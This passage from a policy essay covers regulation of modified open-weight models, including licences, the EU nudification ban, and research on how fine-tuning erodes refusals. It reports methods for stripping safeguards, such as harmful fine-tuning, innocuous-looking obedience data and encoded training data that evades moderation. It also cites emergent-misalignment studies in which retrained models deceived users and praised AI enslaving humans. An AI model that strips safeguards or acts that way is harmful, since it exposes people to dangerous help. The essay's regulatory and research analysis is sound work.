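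Such a licence gives very different results from NVIDIA's clause against weakening guardrails. If the chat model came with the Stable Diffusion terms, the hospital could weaken the model's refusals without breaching the licence, but it might breach the licence by letting the unmodified model advise patients.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 restrict neither use nor modification, and mainly require people to keep the copyright and licence notices. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, so removing its refusals doesn't break the licence. Many open-source developers reject OpenRAIL on principle, because under the standard definition of open source, a licence can't restrict what people use a program for.

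It is uncertain whether a court would enforce licence restrictions on weights. Copyright protects human authorship, and a training run produces weights automatically, so weights may not qualify. If they do, the licensor can sue anyone who copies the model outside the licence terms, including people who never agreed to those terms. An American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the licence is only a contract, which generally binds only the people who accepted it, and someone who got the file from a friend may not have done so.

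A licensor with a good legal claim still has to discover the breach and be willing to sue. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from the weights alone whether one model descends from another, which could help prove that an anonymous upload came from a licensed model. But these methods can't reveal what a private user does with a copy. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to list prohibited modifications in their licences and enforce those prohibitions, much as EU law treats the terms of service of social media platforms. That would end fully permissive releases. It would also be inconsistent with the fifth view, because it would restrict modification.

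### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is the closest law in force to this view. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

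The quoted prohibition doesn't mention safeguards, but the recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons and guide courts without binding them, limit its reach. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says a provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce the forbidden material. A provider also breaks it by offering, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, a general system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The ban therefore does depend on missing safeguards for general systems, while for systems built to undress people it depends on the system's purpose, as the British offence for image generators does.

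The recitals let the provider choose among measures that include cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters. The chosen measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises makers of image, video and audio models to revisit their safeguards.

People who use a system face a narrower rule. According to the rest of the recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, use is unlawful only if the user's purpose is to make the forbidden material. The ban covers a user who gets around a safeguard for that purpose, but not someone who uses a poorly protected system for lawful work or produces a forbidden image by accident. Removing a safeguard is therefore not an offence in itself.

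The ban is less clear about what the original provider must do when other people modify its model. The provider must take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Retraining a model's weights sounds like a significant modification, but if a free program does it in minutes, a regulator could argue that it isn't. After someone reports a circumvention, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. This partly matches the position of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026), which argued in April that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems.

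The ban also applies to AI *systems*, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. Someone who uploads only the weights of a model tuned to undress people in images might argue that this is not yet a system. The Commission may settle some of these questions in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

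The ban's most useful feature for anyone drafting a wider law is that it judges providers by the safeguards in what they release, not by what they changed. Unlike the first view, it therefore treats identical models alike, whoever made them.

### Duties on the original developer

The second group would regulate the developer who first released the weights. Williams and colleagues expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and would add rules for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Original developers are far fewer than modifiers, have more money, and know more about their models. But they can't foresee every modification, and a developer that fears liability may forbid harmless ones.

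Several of the duties that Williams and colleagues list, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning and cutting off those who misuse it, work only for closed models. A developer of an open-weight model could still test before release how modification affects the risks. It could also leave a buffer by making the original safer than the law requires, so that likely modifications don't take it over the limit. If the law capped the harmful-answer rate at 10%, a model released at 5% would stay under the cap even after the hospital's modification raised its rate to 8%.

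As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from tests using deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. They found no standard procedure for these tests and warned that, without one, developers may add superficial safeguards that only look good in an evaluation.

In August, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open models, after a campaign led by NVIDIA and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks their makers should have to reduce risks just as makers of closed models do.

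### Vehicle rules on what owners can adjust

American emission law has long put a duty of this kind on engine makers. 40 CFR 1068.50 covers adjustable parameters, the settings that affect emissions and could be changed after the sale. The maker has to consider which settings a user could change in practice, and the regulator may test the engine at any setting within the user's reach. The maker can either build an engine that meets emission limits at all of those settings or narrow the range with physical stops and locked software.

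An AI rule on this pattern would need to specify a budget of time and money for the person modifying the model, because someone with unlimited time and money can undo any safeguard. For example, it might require the developer to show that a tester with $500 and a weekend could not get the model to give real help with biological weapons.

Engine makers also discourage neglect. Modern diesel trucks use a fluid to clean nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and if the fluid runs out or its system fails, the engine loses power or the truck slows down. According to the reference site DieselNet, this is meant to make operators keep the tank filled with good fluid and not tamper with the controls.

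EPA's *Proposed Rule* (July 2026) would replace the loss of power in new engines with lights or sounds. The agency's main reason is that failures in the fluid system have caused sudden slowdowns and shutdowns for truckers and farmers. EPA had already told makers in March that they could remove a type of sensor to stop inaccurate failure warnings.

In August, Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and other opponents replied in *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the loss of power was the main means of ensuring compliance and that tampering would increase without it. They wrote that a diesel without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxide, and that if only 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from such vehicles could rise by as much as 38% between 2027 and 2055. The final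 rule had not appeared by mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

A similar AI model would become less useful when someone trained away its refusals. It would probably share the trucks' fault of penalising honest people. Fine-tuning on clinical notes shifts refusals by accident, so the hospital's model could stop writing good notes without the hospital knowing why.

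### What tamper-resistant training has achieved

A duty to make safeguards hard to remove can only be as effective as the methods developers have for meeting it. Casper and colleagues reviewed research on tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model keep its protections through later fine-tuning. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the methods have held up much less well in outside tests. The best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights, and ordinary safety training lasted dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. A model that resists one type of modification can also fail against another.

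Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, and in some experiments the resulting models have withstood thousands of steps of further training. In one project that Casper and colleagues cite, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But one version of the method didn't work on gpt-oss, and filtering has also failed for narrower scientific topics. Researchers don't yet know whether it can work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to detect malicious use.

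Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although suitable training data might be harder to obtain. By that estimate, trained refusals would fail a $500 test. A strict duty would therefore stop developers from releasing any capable open model unless they had kept the dangerous knowledge out of it. That may be the right policy for biological weapons, where the harm is extreme and the subject is fairly self-contained, but it would be much too strict for every kind of request that chat models refuse.

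### How widely altered models circulate

In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The total is higher because this figure leaves out models altered with other techniques, though there are fewer of those on the site, according to research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska supported by the Department of Homeland Security. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 repositories on the site and also described a growing number of such models.

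The Financial Times published its own investigation the same month, which the Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In it, the creator of one program for removing safeguards estimated that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since the previous year, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. The reporters also removed the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes without special hardware.

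These numbers are large, but 6,000 models is about 0.3% of the more than 2 million public models on Hugging Face (Hugging Face, 2026). The figure of 13 million downloads is the author's own, and it is not a count of users, because one person or automated program can download the same file many times. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is downloaded that many times in a little over four months.

The tenfold growth since 2024 is no evidence against a ban on publishing altered models, because it happened largely without one. Many people nevertheless conclude from such figures that regulation is futile. They argue that if anyone can strip a model's safeguards in minutes, then safeguards on open models are pointless and only honest companies would obey a ban. MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images although some criminals still obtain them, and that a ban would drive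 dangerous models into places ordinary users avoid. The comparison with guns is imperfect, since nobody can copy a gun for free, but a law can be worth having if it makes a harmful thing less common.

The figures do count against a ban on *making* altered models, since someone who spends ten minutes changing a file at home leaves nothing for an inspector to find. Publication is easier to detect, and researchers could count these models only because people had uploaded them to a public site. Downloads from that site are also concentrated. The top 200 models account for 49.6% of the total, and about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. If altered models follow the same pattern, a host could considerably reduce their circulation by removing the most popular ones.

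Hosts have even more control when they run the models themselves. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image apps on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. MacCarthy would also exert control through cloud companies. This suits the largest models, which need expensive servers, but not small ones that run on a cheap laptop.

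Ordering a host to take files down has limits. Existing copies keep working, foreign sites may ignore the order, and the developer of the safety-removal program is already preparing to keep it available if the main platforms act. To deal with the foreign sites, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers, which would take years even if it succeeded.

A rule on distribution must also define what hosts have to remove. Once uploaders stopped advertising that their models no longer refuse requests, a host would have to test the models, look at their training data or judge their purpose, which are the methods of the second and third views. Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to find models that break their policies. Regulating distribution therefore makes enforcement easier, but it still requires the definition of impairment that this view was meant to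 avoid.

### The four models under this view

The table treats punishment of harmful use, limits on distribution and duties on the original developer as separate rules.

| Invented example | Punish harmful use | Restrict distribution | Duty on the original developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model (5% to 8%) | Lawful | Lawful | The developer should have allowed for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Fiction model (5% to 20%) | Lawful, though a user may commit a crime with it | Depends on how the rule defines a dangerous model | The developer should have tested for such a loss |
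| Unrestricted model (5% to 90%) | Lawful to make, unlawful to use for a crime | Lawful to keep, unlawful to publish | The developer is liable if the refusals were too easy to remove |
| Unfiltered deployment (1% to 5%) | Lawful, though a user may commit a crime with it | Lawful, unless offering a service counts as distribution | The developer can't count a removable filter as protection |

Restricting distribution accommodates safety researchers better than any of the earlier views, because a researcher could build an unrestricted model and keep it in the laboratory without needing an exemption. Uploading the model would be illegal, so researchers who want to share it with colleagues would still need some form of controlled access.

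The duty on the developer gives the oddest result for the unrestricted model. The developer may have trained the refusals as well as anyone could, and would still be liable for a modification that took a stranger ten minutes. The EU's standard of "reasonable and adequate" measures would be fairer, since it requires no more than the state of the art. But the developer would probably have met that standard, and then nobody would be responsible for the modification unless the modifier published it or used it for a crime.

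The same standard would handle the unfiltered deployment more sensibly than a ban on disabling the filter. A regulator would ask whether a system that answers 5% of harmful requests is adequately protected for its users, and would reach the same answer whether the operator had switched the filter off or never installed it.

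## Can ordinary fine-tuning be told apart from deliberate removal?

Unlike a rule about measured loss, a rule about purpose has to distinguish the games studio from a clumsy saboteur, and its enforcers may have little evidence besides the finished model. Since 2023, researchers have fine-tuned chat models on either harmless or harmful data and counted how many harmful requests each model answered afterwards. On average, the models trained on harmful data answered far more, but the two groups' results overlap.

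### Harmless data and lost refusals

Benign fine-tuning means training on data that contains nothing harmful, with no aim of weakening safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured its side effects in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about pictures.

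Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below count only answers graded 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Rate before | Rate after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 19.4 |
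| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 11.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 18.8 |

All five modified models would have been unlawful under a legal margin of five percentage points, or under a rule that the rate could at most double. Yet the researchers had only done what ordinary developers do, and for Llama they had used the officially recommended settings. The invented hospital's rate rose by less, at three points. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

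Harmful data had a much larger effect. After training on 100 harmful requests with full answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 91.8% of the test requests and Llama answered 80.0%. After training on only ten such examples, Llama answered 50.0%. In these runs, a regulator could have told harmful training from harmless by the score alone.

### The harmless data that does most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that the separation disappears for some kinds of harmless data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 examples at a time, repeated each run five times, and tested each resulting model with 520 harmful requests. By their strict count, the original model answered none of these requests. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the five runs differed.

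| The 100 training examples | Average harmful-answer rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples from Alpaca | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Requests for lists, from Alpaca | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Calculations and conversions, from Alpaca | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random Alpaca examples with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Harmless Alpaca examples that the researchers predicted would do most damage | 71.0% | 2.0 |
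| Explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

The highest rate came from harmless data, but an ordinary developer is unlikely to choose those 100 examples by accident, since the researchers searched all of Alpaca to find them. The figures for lists and arithmetic matter more for the law because many innocent training sets contain similar material. Clinical notes, for example, are often lists, and a model that a hospital trained on them might lose far more refusals than one trained on flowing prose.

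### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that a count of refusals does not measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

A later account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and it gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

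This is awkward for a rule about harmful-answer rates. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so it might pass the legal test while volunteering dangerous advice to people who had asked for nothing of the kind. The same paper cites experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had this effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A tester would need open-ended questions as well as harmful requests, and quite a few of them, because the misalignment varies from question to question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

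In one of the 2025 results, the broad misalignment did not appear when the training data gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. But a model learns from the purpose stated in its training data, not from the modifier's private aims, so a malicious modifier could add an innocent explanation and a careless one could forget to include it.

### What has held up on newer models

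*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (May 2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) both still treat it as established that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. OpenTrain's *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a summary of an April paper, extends the concern to models that process sound.

The size of the effect has varied much more than its direction. When He and colleagues trained other models on random Alpaca examples, the harmful-answer rate averaged 25.9% for Llama-3-8B and 34.2% for Google's Gemma-7B, compared with 13.0% for the older Llama. A regulator therefore couldn't use the normal loss of safety in one model as a benchmark for another.

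*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of harmless and harmful modifications. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them have extra protection against tampering. The benchmark also includes some tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but even the largest is much smaller than today's leading open models.

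The researchers applied nine modifications to each of the 21 models. Two were benign and trained the model on ordinary book text, one by updating all the weights and the other by training only a small add-on. Six trained the model on harmful data in different ways. The last manipulated the model's internal representation of each request without changing the weights.

The results are StrongREJECT scores, which rate answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. An average score of 0.35 could come from full answers to about a third of the requests or vague answers to most of them, so it is not the same as a harmful-answer rate of 35%.

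For each modification that changed the weights, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings on each model. They discarded any version whose score on a general exam had fallen by more than 10% and reported the most harmful of the rest. The limit matters because heavy training can produce a model that complies with every request but is no longer competent to help. Without the limit, one method lowered Qwen3-8B's exam accuracy by about 41 percentage points.

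All 21 models had at least one modification that took them above 0.74. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmful modifications averaged 0.85 and the benign ones 0.35.

### Reading the 0.35

The 0.35 is a bad case for benign fine-tuning on book text because it reflects the worst of 40 versions. Reporting the worst version is realistic for people who remove refusals on purpose, since they would keep whichever version refused least. An ordinary developer chooses the settings that make the model best at its task and would pick the most harmful ones only by chance. Typical training on book text therefore probably scores lower, so the usual gap between ordinary and deliberate modification is probably wider than these averages suggest.

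But Hossain and colleagues used only one kind of benign data, and lists or arithmetic might well have done more damage, so the figure isn't an upper limit for harmless data in general. In an earlier version of their study, with a somewhat different set-up, the benign averages for the Llama-3-8B models were between 0.41 and 0.62.

The 0.35 is also the score after training, not the increase that training caused. In a sample of ten answers that the researchers classified by hand, the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three times and replied seven times, although some replies may have been harmless. Part of the 0.35 may therefore have been there before anyone trained the model. In the earlier version of the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before any modification. A regulator who saw only that score might wrongly blame a modifier for behavior that was already present when the maker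 released the model.

### Where deliberate and accidental losses meet

Hossain and colleagues also applied a weakened harmful modification to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only 2% of the training data was harmful, and training stopped after at most 64 small weight updates. The resulting model scored 0.39, which is 0.04 above the benign average and less than half the average for full-strength removal.

The older experiments show an even clearer overlap, with a model deliberately trained on harmful examples scoring as safer than one trained with no harmful aim. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-answer rate was 91.8%. Adding 100 examples of proper refusals to the training data lowered the rate to 23.0%, below the 31.8% produced by ordinary training on Alpaca.

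A score can therefore settle the extreme cases. A model that scores 0.85 after starting low has almost certainly had its safety features removed deliberately, possibly with harmless data hand-picked for that purpose. A model that scores close to its original needs no investigation. For a model at 0.35 or 0.40, the score alone can't show whether the modifier tampered mildly or weakened the safety features by accident.

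The overlap between ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate removal is a problem for laws that punish the modifier's aim, and for effect-based laws that base fines on what the modifier knew. It doesn't matter under a purely effect-based rule, which treats equally dangerous models alike.

### Why harmless training erodes refusals

Researchers don't agree on why ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They also found that larger and noisier updates to the weights generally weakened safety more.

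A more specific explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If a reply starts with "I'm sorry, but", the rest is a refusal, and if it starts some other way, the model tends to carry on and help. This fits the results for lists well, because a model trained to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with an apology. Rewriting the same random answers as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the increase came from the format, not the subject.

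He and colleagues also compared the direction in which different data pushes the weights, on a scale where 1 means the same direction as harmful data and −1 the opposite. Lists scored 0.05, school maths problems 0.01 and random examples about −0.04. The order is suggestive, but all three scores are close to 0. Maths problems scored a fifth as high as lists and eroded refusals about as much (41.0% against 39.4%), so direction alone can't explain the erosion.

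*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists further possible explanations. Refusals may depend on a small share of the weights, which later training easily disturbs. Or a model may be "elastic" and return towards its behaviour before safety training, because it saw so much more data in pre-training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites a case study by Ponkshe and colleagues, *Safety subspaces are not distinct*, which challenges the idea of a small, separate safety region. If they are right, someone doing ordinary fine-tuning has no such region to avoid.

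None of these explanations requires bad intent or identifies damage that only deliberate removal would cause. An investigator deciding the middle cases has to examine more than the model's refusals.

### Looking at the training data

The weakened modification scored almost the same as benign training, but its training data could reveal the difference, because 2% of it was harmful. An inspector who read 200 examples drawn at random from a large dataset of that kind would miss all the harmful ones only about 2% of the time. Stray harmful material wouldn't prove intent, since unfiltered forum posts may contain some, but pairs of harmful requests and full answers would be strong evidence of intent.

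Automated checks need to be accurate, because weak ones can miss most harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful answers through three moderation tools, the tools flagged between 17% and 27% of them. GPT-4, prompted with the usage policy and a grading guide, gave all 100 its highest harmfulness score.

However, clean data doesn't prove that the modifier acted innocently. The same researchers wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but were designed to make a model obedient. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered up to 87.3% of harmful requests. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten. *Safety Offset Learning* also describes attacks that encode harmful material so that each example looks innocent. An inspector should therefore ask how the modifier chose the data as well as what is in it. A hospital that used every note from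 one ward can explain its choice more easily than someone who kept 100 examples out of 50,000.

All this assumes that the inspector can get the training data, which an anonymous uploader won't supply. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work from this year showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activity, which researchers can read by comparing the model with the original. An investigator might eventually be able to work out from the weights roughly what someone had trained the model on.

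### Comparing the model with a control run

Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing a modified model with its original. This shows who caused a loss of safety, but not whether the loss was unusual. To check that, a tester can train a fresh copy of the original model as a control, using the same settings and similar data that nobody selected to weaken refusals.

Suppose a hospital's fine-tuned model answers 8% of harmful requests, and control models fine-tuned on another hospital's notes answer 7%, 8% and 10%. Its loss of safety is then typical of such training. If the hospital's model answered 40%, something other than such training would have to explain the difference.

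He and colleagues in effect carried out this test when they compared their chosen 100 examples with random ones. The chosen examples led to a rate of 71.0% and the random ones to 13.0% (standard deviation 8.6), so chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The test would be much weaker for school maths problems. Random sets of 100 problems led to an average of 41.0% (standard deviation 17.5), so a maths model at 55% would be unremarkable, and a single control run would be of very little use as a comparison.

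Several controls are affordable for small modifications. By the earlier estimate, the hospital's training would take about two minutes on eight chips, so testing the results would account for most of the cost.

It is difficult to decide what counts as similar data. If a modifier's examples are all lists, a control that uses ordinary paragraphs would make ordinary fine-tuning look like deliberate removal, because the list format alone can raise the rate by more than 40 points. The control therefore has to match the data's format and length as well as its subject. But if the tester copies the modifier's own selection of examples, the control will reproduce any deliberate choice in it. A fair control would sample from the source the modifier drew on, such as the full archive of notes.

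A control also can't detect someone who deliberately removes refusals but stays within the normal range. The modified model would probably pass, and only its training data would show that the removal was deliberate.

### Steps that would have kept the refusals

Another test for a middle case is whether the modifier could easily have avoided the loss. The best-known step is to mix examples of proper refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. The rate was 5.5% before training, so the examples prevented a little under half of the increase. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%). A modifier who takes this step can still end up with a model whose safeguards are much weaker, so the law shouldn't treat a remaining loss as proof that the modifier didn't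 try to prevent it.

Following the maker's recommended settings costs nothing and avoids some of the damage from more aggressive training. Choosing training data that does less damage is less practical, partly because few small firms could make the selection. He et al. found 100 maths problems that led to a harmful-answer rate of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random ones. They describe the models' maths results as similar, but the selected problems raised accuracy over the original model by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for random problems.

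Repair after training is possible but may be incomplete. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further harmless training reduced the misalignment score of a model's answer from 95 to 55.

An investigator can turn these steps into a test by repeating the modification with refusal examples added. If the new version performs its intended task equally well and refuses more, losing the refusals contributed nothing to the stated purpose. The modifier was then careless, unaware of a known precaution, or trying to remove the refusals, but the test can't show which. The test is better at clearing a modifier, who can hardly be at fault for omitting a precaution that makes no difference.

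The fiction model, which answers 20% of harmful requests, needs all three checks. Suppose controls trained on other dark stories answer about 12%, and several of the studio's own stories contain working instructions for crimes. Suppose also that a version trained with added refusals writes equally grim scenes but answers only 9%. The model then lost more refusals than its genre required, and the studio could have kept them. The studio's messages and advertising would be the evidence of whether it wanted the extra answers. If the same model came from an anonymous account with no description, an investigator would have to guess what data to use for the controls, and a rate of 20% would not be enough to accuse anyone of deliberate removal.

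## Are safety scores precise enough for a legal limit?

The invented models so far have had exact harmful-answer rates, but a real tester has to estimate the rate by sending a model some harmful requests and grading its answers. These estimates are good enough to identify a model that has stopped refusing most of the harmful requests it once refused. A margin of five percentage points is much harder to enforce, because sampling and grading errors can each be as large as the margin.

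### What a legal limit needs

Emission limits are set in grams per kilometre on a fixed test cycle. Emissions are harder to measure on the road, and the High Court found no "entirely satisfactory" way to isolate the effect of one engine setting in those conditions.

A legal limit on lost safeguards would need a baseline, a set of harmful requests, a method of scoring the answers, a margin, and a stated level of confidence in the result. No certified version of any of these exists for AI. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". It also says that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured.

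Unmodified models also have no common level of safety. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) sent the same 400 harmful requests to six well-known models. Under one set of grading instructions, DeepSeek V3 gave harmful answers to 37.5% of the requests and MiniMax M2 to 0.5%.

### Three possible baselines

Comparing a modified model with the original isolates the modifier's own effect, but it requires estimating a rate for each model, and errors in both estimates affect the result.

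A fixed ceiling for all models needs only one estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on how strictly the tester grades. When Zhang reworded the grading instructions, DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 37.5% to 13.3% on the same answers. The same model could therefore pass or fail a 20% ceiling depending on the wording.

A regulator could also compare a modified model with similar models already on the market. The industry consortium MLCommons does this in its AILuminate benchmark. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference is built from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is graded "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" above 1.5 times and "Poor" above three times. The top grade requires a violation rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's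 rate.

If the reference rate were 5%, the hospital model would have 1.6 times as many violations as the reference and would narrowly miss a "Good" rating. The fiction model, which answers 20% of harmful requests, and the unrestricted model, which answers 90%, would both be rated "Poor".

European regulation already uses a comparison of this sort. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models relaxes some publication duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". However, a market baseline changes over time. If the best small models improve, an unchanged modified model that passed in January could fail in June. The original model is a fixed file, so it would provide a stable baseline, and the effects of grading errors strengthen the case for using it.

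### The hospital model with 500 requests and with 5,000

Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful requests to the original chat model and a separate 500 to the hospital's version. The original gives 25 harmful answers (5%) and the hospital model gives 40 (8%), a difference of three points. Different requests would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

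√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0156, or 1.56 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so here it runs from about 0 to 6 points. If the tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. With 5,000 requests for each model, the same rates give an interval of about 2 to 4 points.

| Model | Requests per model | Measured rise | 95% interval | Result against a five-point margin |
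|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | 500 | 3 points | 0 to 6 | Neither side can prove its case |
| Hospital model | 5,000 | 3 points | 2 to 4 | The hospital can prove that it complied |
| Fiction model | 500 | 15 points | 11 to 19 | The regulator can prove a breach |

With 500 requests, the hospital can't rule out a rise of six points, and the regulator can't rule out that nothing changed. The outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. About 1,200 requests per model would be just enough to clear the hospital if the measured rates were again exactly 5% and 8%. The older experiments on harmless fine-tuning used 330 and 520 requests. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many requests.

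A regulator could widen the margin instead. With a margin of 10 points, 500 requests would be enough to clear the hospital and to prove a breach by the games studio. But a modifier could then triple the original model's rate, from 5% to 15%, without breaking the law. Even this margin might forbid much ordinary fine-tuning, because all five harmless modifications tested by Qi and colleagues raised the rate by more than 11 points. A sensible compromise would be a wide margin for harmful requests in general and a narrow one for the most serious subjects, where a larger test is worthwhile.

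### Using the same requests for both models

The calculation changes if the tester sends the same 500 requests to both models. It then depends on the number of requests that one model refuses and the other answers. Most requests don't help measure the difference between the models, because both refuse them or both answer them. The table below shows one way the hospital's totals could arise.

| | Hospital model refuses | Hospital model answers |
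|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 455 | 20 |
| Original answers | 5 | 20 |

The models disagree on 25 requests, 20 in one direction and five in the other. The difference is still 15 requests, or three points, but the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 4.9 points. The hospital can now barely prove that it stayed within five points. If the totals were the same but the models disagreed on 45 requests (30 and 15), the interval would be 0.4 to 5.6 points and the hospital could not prove it. Pairing therefore helps most when a modification changes few of the model's decisions.

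Researchers already use paired tests. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) used McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two versions differ, because it can detect smaller differences than an unpaired test. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) is closer to a legal rule because it set a margin in advance. It tested whether a technique for generating text faster made models less safe, and treated two versions as equivalent if the data could rule out a difference of more than three points in either direction. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed, and the two that didn't measured general ability rather than safety. In one set of tests, the versions disagreed on only two to four of 953 items. Fine-tuning changes a model's answers far more than that, so a three-point margin would be harder to apply to fine-tuned models.

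### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Sending 5,000 requests to each of two models produces 10,000 answers. Few testers can read that many, so another AI model, called a judge, usually grades them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

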